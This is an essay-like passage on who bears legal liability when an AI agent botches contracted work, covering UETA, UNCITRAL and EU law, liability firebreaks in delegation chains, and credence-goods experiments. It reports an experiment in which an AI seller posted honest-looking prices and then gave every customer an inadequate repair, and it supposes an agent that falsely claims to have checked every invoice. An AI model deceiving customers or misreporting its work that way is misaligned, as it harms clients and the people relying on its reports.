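All of this assumes that the provider is responsible for what its agent did, as US law on electronic contracts has since the 1990s. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. The act covers transactions in which no person reviews what a program does. Its official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own".

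The comments also anticipate programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggest that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover such programs, but they don't say what should change.

The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of the act, lets two agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The same logic probably applies to acceptance. If the wholesaler lets its own agent approve finished work and the agent approves the list without a person checking it, the wholesaler has probably accepted the list. The act settles little else, because it leaves the ordinary rules of contract law unchanged.

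Courts have been unsympathetic to firms that deny responsibility for what their software does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is an international version of the rule. It covers contracts that involve AI, smart contracts and dealings between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024), but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change that. The Model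 Law leaves the legal consequences of the action to other law.

Article 8 adds an exception for unexpected acts. Broadly, the other party cannot rely on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the provider's agent offers to do the whole invoice job for one dollar instead of 10,000. A client that notices the mistake and accepts probably could not enforce the price.

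It may be hard to tell who was using the agent. While the agent only compares invoices, the provider is plainly its user. But if it also emails suppliers in the wholesaler's name to demand refunds, the suppliers will think they are dealing with the wholesaler. The parties should agree in advance who counts as the user, and standard wording may soon help. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved them in May.

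Since January 2026, a California statute has barred any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. A provider in California could therefore argue that the agent misjudged the 3% discount because the client left it off the list.

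### Why European product law rarely helps

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely.

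The wholesaler gets none of these benefits, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used only for work. A manufacturer might be liable if its agent wiped a family's photographs, but not if it missed a 60,000-dollar double payment. US courts usually reach a similar result by refusing product liability claims for purely economic loss. Who pays for most failed jobs therefore depends on the contract.

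The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal covered only claims outside contract, so it would not have helped the wholesaler sue its own provider, but it might have helped the supplier whose money the client wrongly withheld.

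### Proposals for new rules

Legal scholars and lawmakers have proposed several other ways to decide who pays. One is to treat the firm that deploys an agent like an employer, who is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The firm chooses the jobs, writes the instructions, decides how much to check and collects the fee. The client can also find it easily because they have a contract. However, a small firm that rents its model cannot inspect or repair the model. If the supplier releases an update that makes the model misread split invoices, the deploying firm pays for a fault it could not have prevented, though it could try to recover the money from the supplier.

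Strict liability would put the cost on the developer, the only party that can fix a flaw in a popular model for every client at once. Clients would not have to prove negligence in a system that nobody fully understands. But the developer knows nothing about individual jobs. It would pay even when a provider wrote careless instructions or a client forgot to mention a discount, and it would have to charge careful users for the mistakes of careless ones. This rule seems better suited to physical harm than to disputes about invoices.

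Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but an AI program may have no intentions. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging a program's conduct by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way, and holding the people and companies behind it responsible. They argue that a firm that replaces a human with a program should owe no less care than before.

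Suppose an agent reports that it compared every invoice when it compared only half, and the provider passes the report on in good faith. If the fraud exception after acceptance requires a person to have lied, it may not apply. Under an objective standard, a court could treat the report as it would treat the same words from a bookkeeper who had done half the work. But a standard based on people doesn't always suit agents. A reasonable bookkeeper would not read 40,000 invoices in an afternoon, and might never make some of the mistakes that agents make. Courts would have to decide what a reasonable agent can do, and the answer keeps changing as the models improve.

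None of these rules helps a client whose provider has no money. Drivers in most countries must carry insurance for this reason, and lawmakers could require the same of firms that deploy agents, or make them set money aside. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for risky ones. The main obstacle is pricing, because insurers have few past claims to learn from and a single faulty model could produce hundreds of claims at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. Some insurers have started to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses excluding generative AI since January 2026.

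The most radical idea is to make the agent a legal person, like a company. It could then own money, sign contracts and pay damages, even if nobody could identify the people behind it. The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider such a status for the most advanced robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter. Under current US law, an AI system cannot own property or owe damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports, so a court must find a person or company to hold responsible. Legal personhood could make matters worse, because a firm could give its agent 100 dollars, let it take on work that might cause a million dollars of damage, and start a fresh copy after the first lawsuit.

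When a job between two firms fails, holding the deploying firm liable seems the best starting point. The client already has a contract with that firm, and insurance can cover some cases where the firm cannot pay.

### When the agent hires other agents

The provider's agent might pass the foreign-currency invoices to a second agent, which gets exchange rates from a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. The client has no contract with the third agent's firm, so it claims against the provider, which claims against the second agent's firm, which claims against the third's. At each stage, the hiring agent checks the work it receives and passes on a signed record of that check. The client then verifies the provider's own work and confirms that the provider checked the work it ordered from others.

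Liability caps can defeat this arrangement. Suppose the third agent supplies a wrong exchange rate and the client loses 30,000 dollars. The provider charged 10,000 dollars, the second firm 200 and the third firm 2, and each contract caps liability at the fee. The client recovers 10,000 dollars from the provider, which recovers 200 from the second firm, which recovers 2 from the third. The loss falls as follows:

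| Party | Share of the 30,000-dollar loss |
|---|---|
| Client | $20,000 |
| Provider | $9,800 |
| Second firm | $198 |
| Third firm, which made the mistake | $2 |

The third firm has almost no financial reason to get its rates right. Tomašev and colleagues worry more generally that nobody will be accountable at the end of a long chain of delegation, because a user cannot be expected to audit agents several steps away. They suggest a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human client for new authority. Accepting liability protects the user from subcontractors' mistakes.

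With a firebreak at the provider, the client recovers the full $30,000 if the provider can pay. This gives the provider good reason to check the exchange rates against a second source, which might cost a few cents. The provider can also refuse to subcontract, or ask the client to approve the second agent and share the risk.

A firebreak also helps when no single agent broke its contract. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that interactions between agents from different organizations can produce failures beyond the control of any one of them. For example, one agent might write a thousand euros as "1.000", as many Europeans do, and another might read it as one euro, even though both followed their instructions. A client that had to prove which agent was at fault might recover nothing, but a provider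 that has accepted full liability must still pay.

An agent is not a legal person, so a firm with enough money has to back the agent's promise to accept liability. The other option is for the agent to stop and ask for authority, but if agents do this many times a day, people may approve the requests without reading them. To reduce this risk, Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for closer attention only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also want stricter firebreaks for irreversible acts. In the invoice job, the agent could flag errors freely but would need new authority before sending a supplier a demand for money.

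### Liability and verifiability in experiments

The economists Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested whether liability protects buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Their experiment had 936 participants, who acted as sellers or customers. Each customer had a problem that needed either a small or a large repair, and only the seller could tell which. A small repair cost the seller 2 points and a large one 6. A customer whose repair worked earned 10 points minus the price, while a customer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

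The researchers varied two rules. Under liability, a seller had to provide a repair that solved the problem. Under verifiability, a seller could charge only for the repair it had performed, but that repair could still be too small to solve the problem.

Theory predicted that either rule would be enough. With verifiability, a seller could charge 4 points for a small repair and 8 for a large one, earning 2 points either way and having no reason to cheat. Customers could see this from the prices. In practice, sellers offered such prices only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which earned sellers 4 points on a small repair and 2 on a large one, so they earned more by doing the small repair for everyone. Under verifiability alone, customers who needed a large repair got a small one 60% of the time, compared with 53% under neither rule.

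Liability raised the market's share of the possible gains from trade from 18% to 84%, while verifiability alone left it at 16%. Without liability, customers earned about 1 point on average and would have done better to stay out of the market. With liability, they earned 2.1 points, although prices were about 10% higher and most sellers still overcharged when they could. When customers could choose among sellers and remember how each had treated them, verifiability raised that share from 14% to 46%, and liability raised it to 96%.

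The 2025 study *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* repeated the game for a single round, with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some of the roles. The table shows how many customers chose to trade:

| Sellers and customers | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, 16 rounds (2011) | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| People only, one round (2025) | 66% | 66% | 78% |
| AI sellers and human customers | 44–50% | up to 67% | 77–78% |
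| AI only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 67% came from a version of the AI seller that had seen data from human markets and copied people's prices. The prices looked honest and attracted customers, whose trust in verifiability was misplaced because the seller then gave all of them the small repair.

Liability did not stop the AI sellers from charging high prices. With human sellers, four customers together earned 10.1 points and four sellers 5.2. With AI sellers that had seen no market data, the customers earned 7.6 and the sellers 12.4, because the AI always charged the higher price. The model was instructed to consider only the seller's profit, and newer models may behave differently.

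Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the AI to maximize both sides' total earnings, it provided the right repair even without liability, but AI customers could not see this instruction and still refused to trade. In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When customers could see the goal, the market did very well without either rule, because sellers with selfish AIs lost customers. A provider could similarly disclose its agent's standing instructions, but real clients would need some proof that the disclosure was true, whereas the customers in the experiment knew it was.

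For the invoice job, a rerun or a log provides verifiability because it shows how many passes the provider made over the files. However, it does not give the provider a reason to make five passes when five are needed. The experiments suggest that clients should not expect honesty or competition to provide that reason, and the results support making the provider liable for the outcome as well.

### When liability does not deter

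In both experiments, the rules enforced liability perfectly. A seller could not provide too small a repair, so no customer had to discover a fault, prove it or collect damages. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets, because someone has to verify the outcome. Their example is a patient who still feels pain but cannot prove it to a court.

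The difference can be large. Suppose a job might go wrong and cost the client *L*. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers the loss, *q* the chance that the client can then prove the provider caused it, and *M* the most the provider can be made to pay. After a failure, the provider can expect to pay

*d* × *q* × min(*L*, *M*).

Suppose a better model would cost the provider 1,000 dollars more and reduce the chance of a 200,000-dollar loss from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying, because it prevents 2,000 dollars of losses on average. But the provider compares the 1,000 dollars with what it would save in damages:

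| Situation | Average saving in damages |
|---|---|
| The provider always pays the full loss | $2,000 |
| The contract caps liability at the 10,000-dollar fee | $100 |
| The provider has only 50,000 dollars | $500 |
| Clients discover half of the losses and can prove the cause of half of those | $500 |

The provider buys the better model only in the first situation. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes the third, in which a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance guarantees that the client gets paid, but it restores the provider's incentive only if the insurer can tell careful providers from careless ones.

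In the last situation, a court could in theory multiply the damages by four to account for losses that clients never discover or cannot prove. The provider would then owe $800,000 for a $200,000 loss, which many providers could not pay.

Liability requires someone to discover the loss and prove its cause, which also takes checking, so it cannot fully replace the checks that were too difficult before acceptance. It can make them easier, because once the bookkeeper has found the missed double payment, an outsider only needs to examine one invoice and two payments. Liability therefore works best for errors that come to light later on their own, for example when a supplier complains or an auditor reviews the accounts, and does little about a double payment that nobody notices.

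The cause of an error may be unclear even when the error is obvious. The agent may have missed the payment because of a flaw in the model, a careless instruction from the provider or a bank record that the client never handed over. Since the client normally has to prove its case after acceptance, a provider could gain by keeping poor records. A contract can remove this advantage by presuming that the provider caused the error if the provider cannot produce the agent's log.

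Full liability also gives the client less reason to be careful. A client that knows the provider will cover every missed double payment may not bother to compile a complete list of discounts, or may wait months to reclaim money from a supplier that is visibly in trouble. Under contract law, the client already cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. The parties can go further and agree that the client bears a fixed share of any loss, say 10%, like an insurance deductible. For the missed 60,000 dollars, the provider would then owe 54,000.
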